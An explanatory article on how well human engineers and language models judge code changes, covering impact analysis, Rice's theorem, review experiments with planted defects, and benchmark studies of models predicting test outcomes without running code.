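# Can AI judge code changes as well as human engineers, and would tests and review still be needed?

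## Code changes, tests and review, and what it means to judge a change

A computer program is a collection of text files, and engineers alter a working program by editing them. They group related edits into a code change, also called a patch, which a team accepts or refuses as a unit. Before accepting it, someone has to judge what it will do. Software teams rarely trust that judgement alone, so they also use tests, which run the program on chosen inputs, and code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change. Since 2025, language models have written many code changes themselves, so it is now a practical question whether they can judge a change as well as an engineer can and, if they can, whether tests and review are still worth the effort.

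### The path of one change

Suppose an online shop's program contains a function (a named piece of code that other code can call) that returns a customer's orders, newest first. The support team wants the largest orders at the top of the customer page, so an engineer changes one line to make the function sort by amount instead of date. In a distant part of the program, the refund feature calls the same function and takes the first order on the list, because that was always the latest. After the edit, the program doesn't crash, but a customer who wants a refund for yesterday's purchase gets one for their largest order instead. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, similarly use a changed sorting criterion to show how an edit in one place makes edits necessary in another.

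The engineer edits a private copy of the program and then runs the test suite, the project's stored collection of tests. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, gives a tiny example that asks a calculator to subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the result is −3. The shop might have a test that creates three orders on three days and checks that the latest comes back first. That test now fails, as it should, because the edit was meant to change how orders are sorted. So the engineer rewrites the test. A failing test can mean that the code is wrong or that the test checks for behavior nobody wants any more, and someone has to decide which. The suite will expose the refund problem only if somebody has written a refund test with several orders in which the latest is not also the largest. Engineers call this kind of problem a regression, meaning that a change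 broke something that used to work.

Review comes next. At Google, whose book describes the procedure in detail, the author uploads the change with a description, and reviewers see a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of old and new. They comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google requires three approvals, though one person often gives all three. Another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the program agrees that the change belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks the style. The author may then merge the change, which means adding it to the shared version of the program. In public projects, the proposed change is called a pull request, and the people who decide on it are called maintainers. In the shop's case, the diff shows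 one altered sort and one altered test, but not the refund code.

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it considers a task done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the suite again. The agent from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, also handles the pull request. After someone assigns it a written request, it opens a draft pull request, makes its edits, runs tests, requests a person's review and revises after comments. These tools spread quickly. *Agentic Much* (2026), a survey of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026.

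An agent has to judge the change at several points. It must decide whether to alter the code or the test when the date-order test fails, and whether the work is finished when the suite passes. By default, the loop ends when the agent decides the work is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the agent as returning "something it believes works".

### Four questions in one

Understanding a code change means answering at least four questions, and an engineer can answer any one of them correctly while getting the others wrong.

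One question is what the edited code now does. In the shop, it returns orders by amount, largest first, but a reader could still miss some details. If the function compares amounts without converting currencies, it will put an order for 9,000 yen above one for 200 euros. Two orders of equal amount may come out in either sequence. A reader can usually settle such points from the function itself and the rules of the language, so this question is the best suited to judging by reading, which means deciding from the code alone, without running it.

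Judging a change includes working out its impact set, which is all the parts of a program that the change affects or that must change because of it. Stengg and colleagues separate the edits that carry out the request from those that become necessary only as a consequence, and they cite earlier research in which finding the affected parts often took more effort than the intended edit. Finding them is hard because code comes to depend on behaviour that nobody promised. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's Law, which says that given enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Warnings do not prevent it. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, from the team behind Google's shared C++ libraries, describes a function in which a comment warned that the algorithm might change. Tests and production systems still came to rely on the existing behaviour,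 which held up later improvements. Compilers, which translate source code into runnable form, have the same problem. MaskRay's *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes compiler output that changes because a sorting routine in an underlying library now places equal items differently.

The sort-order problem has happened on a large scale. Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a public service that looks up the numeric address behind a website's name. A reply can contain alias records, which map one name to another, followed by the address. Neuteboom's *What came first* describes how, in December 2025, a Cloudflare engineer tried to save memory by changing how the code joined two lists, which sometimes put aliases after the address. Most client software still worked. But a standard Linux component read each reply once from top to bottom, skipped the address because it did not yet match the expected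 name, and treated the reply as empty. Three models of Cisco network switch went into reboot loops. The change had reached Cloudflare's testing environment on 10 December. The worldwide release began late on 7 January 2026. Cloudflare declared an incident the next evening, when more than 90% of its servers had the new version, and then withdrew the release.

The edit was a few lines long, and the new order was easy to see in it. But no reader could have learned from those lines, or from any other file at Cloudflare, how software on other people's machines would handle the new order. Part of a change's impact set can lie outside everything the judge can read.

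Judging whether the result is what was wanted means comparing it with the specification, the written or unwritten understanding of what the program is supposed to do. If the support team wrote "largest orders" but meant the largest unpaid balances, the change is wrong even though the function sorts flawlessly. Written specifications can be ambiguous too. The 1987 internet standard that governs Cloudflare's replies describes an answer as "possibly preface[d]" by aliases, which Neuteboom doesn't read as a firm requirement. Cloudflare's engineers had originally put the aliases first, but because the wording was ambiguous, they had written no test to keep them there.

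Judging a change includes deciding whether it should be made at all. The engineer could have left the shared function alone and sorted the list on the customer page, or the page may be due for removal next month. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, has the reviewer ask whether the change belongs in this codebase and whether now is a good time for it. These questions concern priorities and upkeep, so a reviewer can't answer them by tracing code, however skillfully.

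Rejections of agents' work show how much this last question matters in practice. *VeeReview* (2026) cites an analysis by Abujadallah and colleagues of fixes proposed by agents. Maintainers rejected 46.41% of the fixes, and the reasons in a sample of 306 rejections included relevance as well as implementation faults. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. The code in a duplicate or abandoned pull request may have nothing wrong with it. Researchers reconstructed these reasons after the fact, so the shares are rough, but they are enough to show that a merge rate is not a reliable measure of whether a model understands what its code does.

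### What no procedure can decide

Two versions of a program are semantically equivalent when they behave identically on every valid input. Engineers care about equivalence when a change is meant to tidy the code without changing its behavior, or when two people have written competing fixes for the same bug. No procedure can correctly determine, for every pair of versions, whether they are equivalent.

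The reason starts with Alan Turing's 1936 result that no checker can always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to build a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program and use the checker to predict whether that program finishes when run on its own text. It would then run forever if the checker predicted finishing, and stop otherwise. When run on its own text, the contrary program would do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted about it, so the checker would be wrong.

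Equivalence inherits the problem, and the shop's sort function is enough to show it.

1. Pick any program and any input for it, and call the pair the puzzle.
2. Write a second version of the sort function that first runs the puzzle, throws away the result, and then sorts exactly as the original does.
3. If the puzzle finishes, the two versions return the same lists, apart from a delay. If it runs forever, the second version never returns anything.
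4. So the two versions are equivalent exactly when the puzzle finishes. Anyone who could always decide equivalence could always decide whether a program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial semantic property, meaning any property of what a program does (as opposed to how its text looks) that some programs have and others lack. "Returns the newest order first" and "meets this specification" are both such properties.

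The proof applies to any procedure, no matter who or what carries it out. A language model together with its tools is a program, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem also applies to an engineer with an infallible method, because someone could turn that method into a program. If human insight follows no method, the proof doesn't cover it, but every engineer still misjudges some programs. More intelligence or experience doesn't change the limit for models or engineers.

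The theorem rules out only a procedure that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program. A procedure can still be right about nearly all the programs people write, or sometimes answer "don't know", or err only on the side of caution. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) addresses Turing's own question, whether a program finishes. Proving this is "not always impossible", and the paper describes a method that scales to large programs by building the argument up in pieces.

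The hard cases also tend to be contrived. Suppose the puzzle in front of the shop's sort were a search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. Until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, nobody could have said whether the two versions were equivalent. People don't deliberately put such puzzles in shop software. They write functions that colleagues can follow, and anyone who looks at the refund code will see that it takes the first item. The practical difficulty is knowing to look there. Rice's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect machines to judge ordinary changes better or worse than people do, and how often either is right has to be measured.

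### A substitute that can be measured

Measuring how well a model judges patches requires a right answer to compare with. No general method can determine whether two patches are truly equivalent, so researchers use a narrower relation. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) defines two patches as equivalent modulo tests if and only if running the project's test suite gives identical pass and fail outcomes for both. The suite consists of tests that arrive with a fix, which fail before it and pass after it, and older tests that must keep passing. Running the suite on each patch gives the right answer, so no expert has to label anything. A model can then try to predict that answer by reading the code without running it.

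But the verdict reflects only what the tests check. Suppose one patch for the shop changes the shared function and so misdirects refunds, while another sorts the list on the customer page and harms nobody. If the tests check the page but never try a refund for a customer with several orders, the two patches are equivalent modulo tests. So are two patches that are wrong in different ways but fail the same tests. A high score on this measure shows that a model can predict test results, which is part of knowing what code does, but it bears on the other three questions only as far as the tests cover them.

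### Precision and recall

Finding an impact set calls for a different kind of score, because a reviewer can both name features that aren't affected and miss ones that are. Suppose the new sort order affects four features: refunds, a monthly email, a spreadsheet export and a loyalty scheme. A reviewer names five features, three of them correctly. Precision is the share of the named items that are right, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of the right items that the reviewer named, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Either is easy to raise alone. A reviewer who named every feature in the program would have perfect recall but very low precision, and one who named only refunds would have perfect precision but 25% recall. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 67% here.

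Measuring recall requires a complete list of what the change affected, and such lists are hard to obtain. Stengg and colleagues built theirs by labelling the code that developers had altered in past bug fixes. A list built this way leaves out code that developers should have altered but didn't, such as the shop's refund code.

Precision and recall also apply to the decision to accept or refuse a change. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed changes are wrong, and a reviewer flags 12 changes, 6 of which are wrong. Precision is 50% and recall is 60%. The 4 wrong changes that the reviewer accepted are false acceptances. The reviewer gave the correct verdict on 90 of the 100 changes, but a reviewer who approved everything would also have been correct on 90, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of wrong changes in the sample.

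### As well as which engineer?

"As well as a human engineer" has no fixed meaning until someone says which engineer, and under what conditions.

Engineers differ in skill, so the comparison depends on which engineer a model has to match. Under Google's rules, any engineer may confirm that a change does what it claims, but only an owner of that part of the program may approve adding it. A model that matches the average engineer might replace the first reviewer. To replace the owner, it would have to match an expert, mainly in judging whether the change belongs in the program at all.

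Tools matter at least as much. The model in Ugare and Chandra's experiments could explore all the project's files and run small scripts of its own to see how the programming language behaves, but it could not run the project's code or tests, or look at the history of past changes. An engineer at work can do all of that, and so can most agents in daily use. Anthropic's, for example, gives the model the same command line that its user has. The engineer can also ask the refund team in person. If one side in a comparison can run the program and the other can only read a diff, the comparison mostly measures the value of running the program.

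Familiarity with the code also affects how well someone can judge a change. The person who wrote the refund feature may remember at once why the order of the list matters, while an equally able engineer who joined last week has no such memory. But Google also values a reader who doesn't share the author's perspective and so notices what is hard to follow. By default, each session of Anthropic's coding agent starts without the earlier conversations, which makes it like a newcomer. However, it can search the whole project in moments, and it loads standing instructions from the project's members and notes saved from previous sessions. Whether it has this background on the refund code may depend on whether a person or an earlier session wrote it down.

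## How well human engineers judge code changes

Engineers judge code changes well enough to keep very large programs running, but researchers have found many misses in their individual judgements. At the telecom company Ericsson, experienced developers predicted only about a third of the code units their project would need to change. In controlled experiments, reviewers often missed mistakes that researchers had planted in a short code change. Results vary so much with the reviewer, the mistake and the instructions that there is no single human score for a model to match.

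### Predicting what will have to change

Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, followed one Ericsson project for four years and two releases. Before writing code for each release, the developers listed the parts of the existing program that they expected each new requirement to change. This was part of their normal work, and the project used the lists to estimate costs and choose which requirements to build. The program was written in C++, in which programmers divide code into classes that group data with the functions that work on it. The researchers later compared the predicted classes with those the developers had edited.

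Jönsson and Lindvall, in *Impact Analysis*, give the counts for the program's 136 classes:

| | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to change | 30 | 0 |
| Not predicted to change | 64 | 42 |

Every class the developers predicted would change did change (100% precision), but they predicted only 30 of the 94 classes that changed (32% recall). For individual requirements, the number of classes that changed was between one and seven times the number predicted. Some requirements that looked small turned out to be large, and vice versa, which matters when a project uses the predictions to decide how much work it can take on.

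The developers were right about 72 of the 136 classes, or 53%. Predicting that every class would change would have been correct for 69%, but it would be useless for planning because every requirement would seem to need the same amount of work. That prediction scores 0 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The developers scored 0.22, which is better than chance. The classes they named usually did change, but they missed many others that changed too.

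The engineers did not realise this. In a companion paper on one of the releases, *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems* (1998), they said they were sure of the number of classes but less sure of the hours of work. Over the whole project, Lindvall and Sandahl found that developers were unaware of both their strengths and their weaknesses in predicting change. Jönsson and Lindvall add that developers tend to predict the least work that could be needed, and often cannot believe an analysis that produces a cautious upper estimate. An engineer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a change affects nothing else.

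This was one project in the 1990s, and the developers had a harder task than a reviewer does because the change did not exist yet. They could also build a requirement differently than they had first proposed, so some of the misses reflect later design decisions. The 32% is therefore not an estimate of how often reviewers overlook the consequences of a finished change. But a reviewer who has to think of the shop's refund code, which is not in the diff, faces much the same problem as the Ericsson developers.

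This result also affects how researchers should score tools. Tóth, Hegedűs and colleagues, in *Comparison of Different Impact Analysis Methods and Programmer's Opinion*, ranked algorithms for finding affected code by how closely they matched the opinions of a group of programmers. They asked programmers because the idea of an impact set is usually inexact and depends on context. Under this method, a tool that correctly named the 64 classes that the Ericsson experts missed would have scored badly for disagreeing with them.

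### Finding planted defects

A finished change is easier to study because researchers can plant defects in it and count how many a reviewer finds. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) gave 92 participants, most of them professional developers, one or two changes to a small open-source project they were unlikely to know. Together, the two changes contained nine bugs, such as a faulty copy-and-paste or a wrong boundary check, and five maintainability issues, such as misleading names, that make code harder to work on later. Some participants saw the tests first, some the production code (the code that does the program's work) first, and some only the production code.

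On average, participants found 28% to 33% of the bugs in the production code, whatever order they reviewed the files in. Those who began with the tests found 40% of the bugs in the tests, compared with 17% for those who began with the production code. But they found only 8% of the maintainability issues in the production code, while those who began with that code found 21%. The groups' average times ranged from about five and a half to just over seven minutes per review and did not differ significantly, so reading the tests first seems to have shifted reviewers' attention towards the tests without increasing it overall. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change. One developer surveyed by Spadini and colleagues said, "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get".

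Neither years of professional experience nor how often people reviewed code significantly predicted how many production bugs they found. Reviewers still differ a great deal in how many defects they find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants read a change with two planted defects. About a third found neither, a third found one, and a third found both.

Planted defects are easy to count, but they make the review task artificial. Spadini and colleagues deliberately used more bugs per file than real changes contain, and nobody depended on the result. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran their experiment in a live project at Lucent, where developers were building a compiler for a telephone switching system. The project used inspections, formal reviews in which people first read the code alone and then meet to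 agree on its defects. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the researchers randomly chose reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers and varied the size and number of the teams.

These arrangements made no significant difference to the number of defects found, although the researchers stopped using a lone reviewer in a single session because that arrangement was ineffective. Only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while reading alone turned out to be true defects. Most of the rest concerned readability or coding style, or led to no change.

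Nobody knew how many defects the Lucent code contained. The researchers considered estimating the total from the overlap between reviewers' findings, as ecologists estimate a fish population from how many marked fish they catch again. The method failed, partly because reviewers of the same code often found completely different defects. This makes it surprising that larger teams did not clearly find more defects. The number of defects varied between pieces of code, which may have hidden a modest benefit from larger teams.

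Instructions made the largest difference in any of these experiments. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. The code had two security flaws: it copied users' sensitive details into a log file when a database request failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. One group got no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Two of those three also got a checklist. One checklist had 22 general questions, and the other had 7 that all applied to this change.

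| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

With instructions, the share of flaws that reviewers found rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but eight is the ratio of the odds. Checklists brought no significant further improvement, even though they included questions about these flaws, and more than half of the reviewers with a checklist still missed the logging problem.

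Most of the uninstructed reviewers could presumably have done better, since one sentence of instruction helped so much. Several said they had been focusing on other things, such as the structure of the code. Others did not know that MD5 was unsafe, and an instruction to focus on security would not have fixed that. A team also cannot ask its reviewers to focus on everything at once. The researchers had removed other problems from the code, so the experiment could not show what else reviewers miss while looking for security flaws.

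A model that found the MD5 flaw in 40% of its attempts would therefore do better than one group of engineers and worse than the other three. Anyone who claims that a model matches human reviewers has to state what the humans were asked to look for.

### The claim that reviews do not find bugs

In 2015, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft published *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a title people still repeat. Its best-known figure is that only about 15% of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites the 2015 paper as showing that reviews miss deep errors of logic.

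Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* explains that this figure cannot support the title because it is a share of comments, while the title is a claim about defects. If reviewers write 100 comments on a batch of changes and 15 of them each identify a different defect, the share is 15% regardless of how many defects the batch contained. The reviewers would have found 75% of the defects if there were 20, but only 10% if there were 150. Another 100 comments about variable names would halve the share to 7.5%, even though the reviewers had found the same number of defects.

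Even taken at face value, 15% is substantial. At four comments per review, the example Entropic Thoughts uses, it would mean an average of 0.6 comments about defects per review. If those comments fell at random, roughly half of all reviews would contain at least one. But the article overstates the case when it calls review "ridiculously effective". It relies partly on a finding that reviewers uncover about one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of the day. Like the 15% figure, that rate doesn't show how many defects they miss.

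Other studies of what reviewers write have found results similar to Microsoft's. At Lucent, 18% of the issues recorded at inspection meetings were true defects. *Does Order Matter?* cites a study by Siy and colleagues in which 75% of the defects found in review affected future maintenance rather than what the program did. Reviewers may spend so much effort on maintenance because review also serves purposes other than finding bugs. Engineers' impressions can differ from these counts. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed engineers who write scientific software, and they named code mistakes and design issues as the problems that reviews most often identify.

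Only studies with a full list of the defects, such as the experiments with planted defects, can measure the share that reviewers find. Reviewers in these studies regularly found some defects, which contradicts the claim that reviewers do not find bugs, but the results give no reason to expect a reviewer to find most of them. It is still unclear whether reviewers catch deep errors of logic, because the 15% figure does not measure depth and the planted defects were mostly common mistakes.

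In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three large open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a directory of code), they calculated review coverage, the proportion of changes that had been reviewed, and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Their statistical models accounted for other likely causes of defects, such as a component's size and its earlier defects.

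Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component with coverage under 60%, and at least two if coverage was under 6%.

Review had also covered every change in 222 (87%) of the 254 Qt 5.0.0 components that turned out to have defects. Taking this as evidence against review would be the same mistake as with the 15% figure, because about 90% of all the components had full coverage, so most of the defective ones were bound to have it too. It is more useful to compare defect rates between fully reviewed components and the rest. By the paper's counts, 18% of the fully reviewed components in Qt 5.0.0 had defects, compared with 23% of the others. In the next Qt release, the figures were 11% and 35%. In ITK, the fully reviewed components had defects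 more often, at 16% compared with 4%, perhaps because many of the other components had hardly changed.

The way people reviewed changes predicted defects more consistently than whether they reviewed them at all. McIntosh and colleagues looked separately at components with full review coverage, leaving out VTK because it had too few of them. In all three remaining releases, components had more defects when more of their changes were approved without any comment from a teammate. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five defects in a component where at least 84% of the changes were approved only by their own authors. This doesn't prove that discussion prevents defects, because a team that has lost interest in a component may both discuss it less and test it less. But the pattern fits the experiments, in which the benefit of a review depended on what the reviewer paid attention to.

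### What engineers know that is not in the code

Most participants in the experiments were reading unfamiliar code alone. Engineers at work usually know something about the program, and this seems to help them more than years in the profession do. In the Microsoft data that Entropic Thoughts reports, authors found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, this rose to about 67%, and by the fourth it reached the project's long-term average. Authors judged usefulness themselves, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many defects a reviewer catches.

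All the developers in Lindvall's research said they questioned colleagues and read the source code to work out what a requirement would affect. Only about half also used the project's design models, which developers considered too vague and probably out of date. They thought asking someone who knew took less effort than searching through documents. Jönsson and Lindvall cite an experiment by Bratthall and colleagues which suggested that a record of the reasons for design decisions could, in some cases, make impact analysis faster and better.

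For *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017), Borg, Alégroth and Runeson interviewed 14 engineers at a company that makes safety-critical industrial control systems. Before committing a code change there (recording it in the project's history), a developer must complete a form with 12 questions, such as which versions contain the problem, which requirements and manuals the change affects, and which tests must be rerun. Developers cannot answer most of these from the edited lines alone. The engineers searched and browsed databases, asked colleagues and followed trace links, which are stored connections between items such as a requirement and the code that implements it. They disagreed on the best method, and some found the links of little use.

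Borg and colleagues also describe earlier research on why engineers turn to people. In Milewski's survey of 84 software engineers, respondents tended to prefer documents for looking up facts and colleagues for diagnosing a problem. Hertzum observed 16 project meetings and concluded that software engineers favour nearby sources mainly because they trust them more.

In the security experiment, having been through a security incident did not significantly predict who found either flaw, once the researchers accounted for reviewers' other experience and habits. However, the only uninstructed reviewer who found the logging flaw worked at a bank and credited the company's warning emails about sensitive data in logs.

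Finally, engineers can run the program. The projects that McIntosh and colleagues studied use a review tool called Gerrit, which has separate roles for reviewers, who read and criticise the change, and verifiers, who run tests to check that it works and has not caused a regression. Verifiers may be people or automated systems. One developer whom Spadini and colleagues interviewed sometimes tries a change by hand when the tests do not cover all of a program's user interface.

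These aids reduce mistakes but don't eliminate them. The Ericsson developers were experienced, worked on the program every day and could question their colleagues, yet they still missed 64 of the 94 classes. However, nobody had written the change yet, so they couldn't run it.

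## How well models predict what a change does without running it

Language models can now predict the test results of many code changes just by reading the code. In the most direct experiment, which Ugare and Chandra published in March 2026, an agent judged 93% of 200 changes correctly. Correct here meant matching the test results, but the agent could read both the tests and a correct fix first. Models scored lower in other experiments, where they had less help or the code was unfamiliar, and they often could not give a valid proof for a correct verdict.

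### Two fixes that only look equivalent

Ugare and Chandra showed agents pairs of changes and asked whether both would get the same test results. One pair comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django can print a year as two digits, but it went wrong for years before 1000. Two proposed fixes each replaced one line:

- Change 1: `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`
- Change 2: `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`

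The first change appears to pad the year to four digits and keep the last two, so 476 becomes 0476 and then 76. The second takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100 and pads it to two digits, which also gives 76. An agent with an ordinary prompt reasoned this way and concluded that the changes were equivalent.

Change 1 crashes because the file that both changes edit defines a function named `format`, the same name as one of Python's built-in functions. Python looks up a name in the current function first, then in the rest of the file, and only then among the built-in functions. Change 1 therefore calls the file's own `format`, which expects a date. It receives the number 476, tries to read the day from it and stops with an error. The two edited lines don't show this, and an engineer who knew Python well could easily make the same mistake.

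Ugare and Chandra tried to prevent such mistakes with a template the agent had to fill in before answering. They call the method semi-formal reasoning because the agent writes in ordinary language but follows the structure of a proof.

| What the agent must write | In the Django case |
|---|---|
| Premises: what each change edits and what the tests check | Change 1 calls `format` on the year, change 2 takes a remainder, and a test checks a year before 1000 |
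| A trace of each test: whether it passes with each change, and why | With change 1 the test fails, because the file's `format` needs a date. With change 2 it passes |
| A counterexample, or a reason why none exists | The test for years before 1000 |
| A conclusion that follows from the definition of equivalence modulo tests | Not equivalent |

Filling in the second row led the agent to the second definition. To say why the test would pass or fail, it had to find out what `format` does, so it searched the file. However, no program checks what the agent writes in the template. The paper says an agent using the template "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but the agent sometimes did both.

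### What the template improved

The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problem reports from open-source projects, mostly in Python. Each task includes the accepted fix and the tests that check it. Most of the other experiments on judging or writing fixes use the same set or a closely related one.

For their first experiment, Ugare and Chandra took changes that different agents had written for the same task and selected 170 difficult pairs. In some pairs the changes looked alike but only one passed all the tests, and in the rest both passed. With an ordinary prompt, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 judged 78.2% of the pairs correctly. With the template it judged 88.8% correctly, but took an average of 28 steps per pair instead of 10.

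The published percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. With those totals, the template cut mistakes from 22 to 7 on the equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on the non-equivalent ones. So the template mostly stopped the agent from reporting differences that did not exist, and the Django case is less typical of its benefits than it looks. Even with the template, Opus 4.5 judged 17% of the non-equivalent pairs to be equivalent, which amounts to accepting a wrong change as a match for a correct one.

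The second experiment was closer to practical use. Ugare and Chandra had Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, judge whether each of 200 changes was equivalent to the accepted fix. An agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written the changes, and half of them were correct.

| How the model judged | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the task and the two changes only | 80.0% | 86.0% |
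| The same, plus the full text of the edited files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free exploration of the project | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploration with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A program that only measured how similar the two texts were got 73% right. That is a fairer baseline for the 93% than the 50% expected from a coin toss, although it is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same changes. Exploring the project helped Opus 4.5 only when it also had the template, which specified what to look for. With the template, it made 14 mistakes instead of 26. With only 200 changes, chance alone could shift the 93% by three or four points either way.

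Opus 4.5 still made three kinds of mistakes. Sometimes it assumed what a function did without following the code to the end, even though the template explicitly required it to do so. Sometimes it guessed what a function did from its name, because the source code of the outside library it came from was unavailable. And sometimes it noticed a real difference but wrongly decided that it would not affect any test. An agent could avoid the second kind of mistake if it had the library's code, and running the tests would expose all three.

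The template did not help in every case. In another task, the agent received a failing test from a Java project and had to name the faulty lines. With the template, Opus 4.5 found every faulty place within five guesses for 47.8% of 90 bugs, up from 43.3%, while Sonnet 4.5 fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. On 15 questions about how specific code behaves, Opus 4.5 improved from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 84.2% to 84.8%. Ugare and Chandra suggest that the benefit may level off when a model is already strong at a task. That could explain the results on the questions, where Sonnet 4.5 started ahead of Opus 4.5, but not those on the Java bugs, where it started well behind. With so few questions and bugs, the differences may also be partly noise.

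### What an answer key made of tests can show

The experiment grades the agent against test results, so it counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake. If no test covered refunds in the online shop, an agent that noticed the misdirected refunds would be marked wrong for calling the two versions different. The scores therefore can't show that an agent's judgement is better than the tests'. The full template even tells the agent to analyse only edge cases that the existing tests exercise, so an agent that followed it would ignore the refund problem.

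Tests can also fail a good change. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests from real projects are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the reported problem. Some of the agent's 14 mistakes may therefore have been mistakes in the tests, but we can't tell which from the answer key.

The agent also had information that a reviewer usually lacks. It could read the tests written for the accepted fix and, in the second experiment, the fix itself. Comparing a change with a known correct answer is easier than judging it on its own. This comparison suits Ugare and Chandra's purpose, which is to train coding models on old tasks without having to set up every project to run. But when a change is new, there is no correct version to compare it with.

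These tasks may also have been in the models' training data. SWE-bench is public, and Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, cites research by Liang and colleagues in which leading models could identify the faulty files from the problem report alone. Ugare and Chandra answer that any such advantage affects both prompts equally. This is a reasonable defence of the improvement from 87% to 93%, but the 93% itself could still be inflated. The agent was given the accepted fix in the second experiment, so remembering it would have added little. Remembering how a project such as Django works could have helped more, and an agent would lack that advantage on a company's private code.

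Anthropic has since replaced both models. Later experiments used newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but on different tasks, so they do not show how much the 93% figure has risen.

### Judging without the tests in view

Shum and colleagues built SWE-RM, a model trained specifically to judge code changes, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected agents' attempts at programming tasks, ran the tests on each result, and trained the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the attempt had succeeded. The probability it gives to "yes" is the attempt's score, between 0 and 1.

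Such a score can be used to choose among several attempts at a task. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tried each one once, and 74.6% when it made 32 attempts at each and SWE-RM picked one. For the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the share solved rose from 51.6% to 62.0%.

A judge can pick a good attempt out of 32 without scoring each one reliably, so Shum and colleagues also used two stricter measures. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. The other measure is calibration. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores 0.9 are correct. Two early versions of the judge were almost equally good at picking attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 9.5 points and one was three times better calibrated. When the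 researchers used these judges' scores to train a coding model, one training run improved steadily and the other collapsed. A team deciding whether to accept a single change needs a judge that does well on the stricter measures. With the best mix of training data, the AUC was about 80% on the smaller model's attempts and 75% on the larger model's, so the stronger model's mistakes seem to have been harder to detect.

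Judges improve when they can search the project. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model the request, a correct fix and the change to be judged, but not the tests. The model writes two to four questions, such as whether the change could break another part of the program. Copies of the model then search the project for answers without running anything, and the model uses their findings to give a verdict. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 81.0%, compared with 66.7% for the best earlier trained judge and 75.9% for GPT-5.4, a far larger model without special training for the task. On a second benchmark, the new judge scored 72.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 59.5%.

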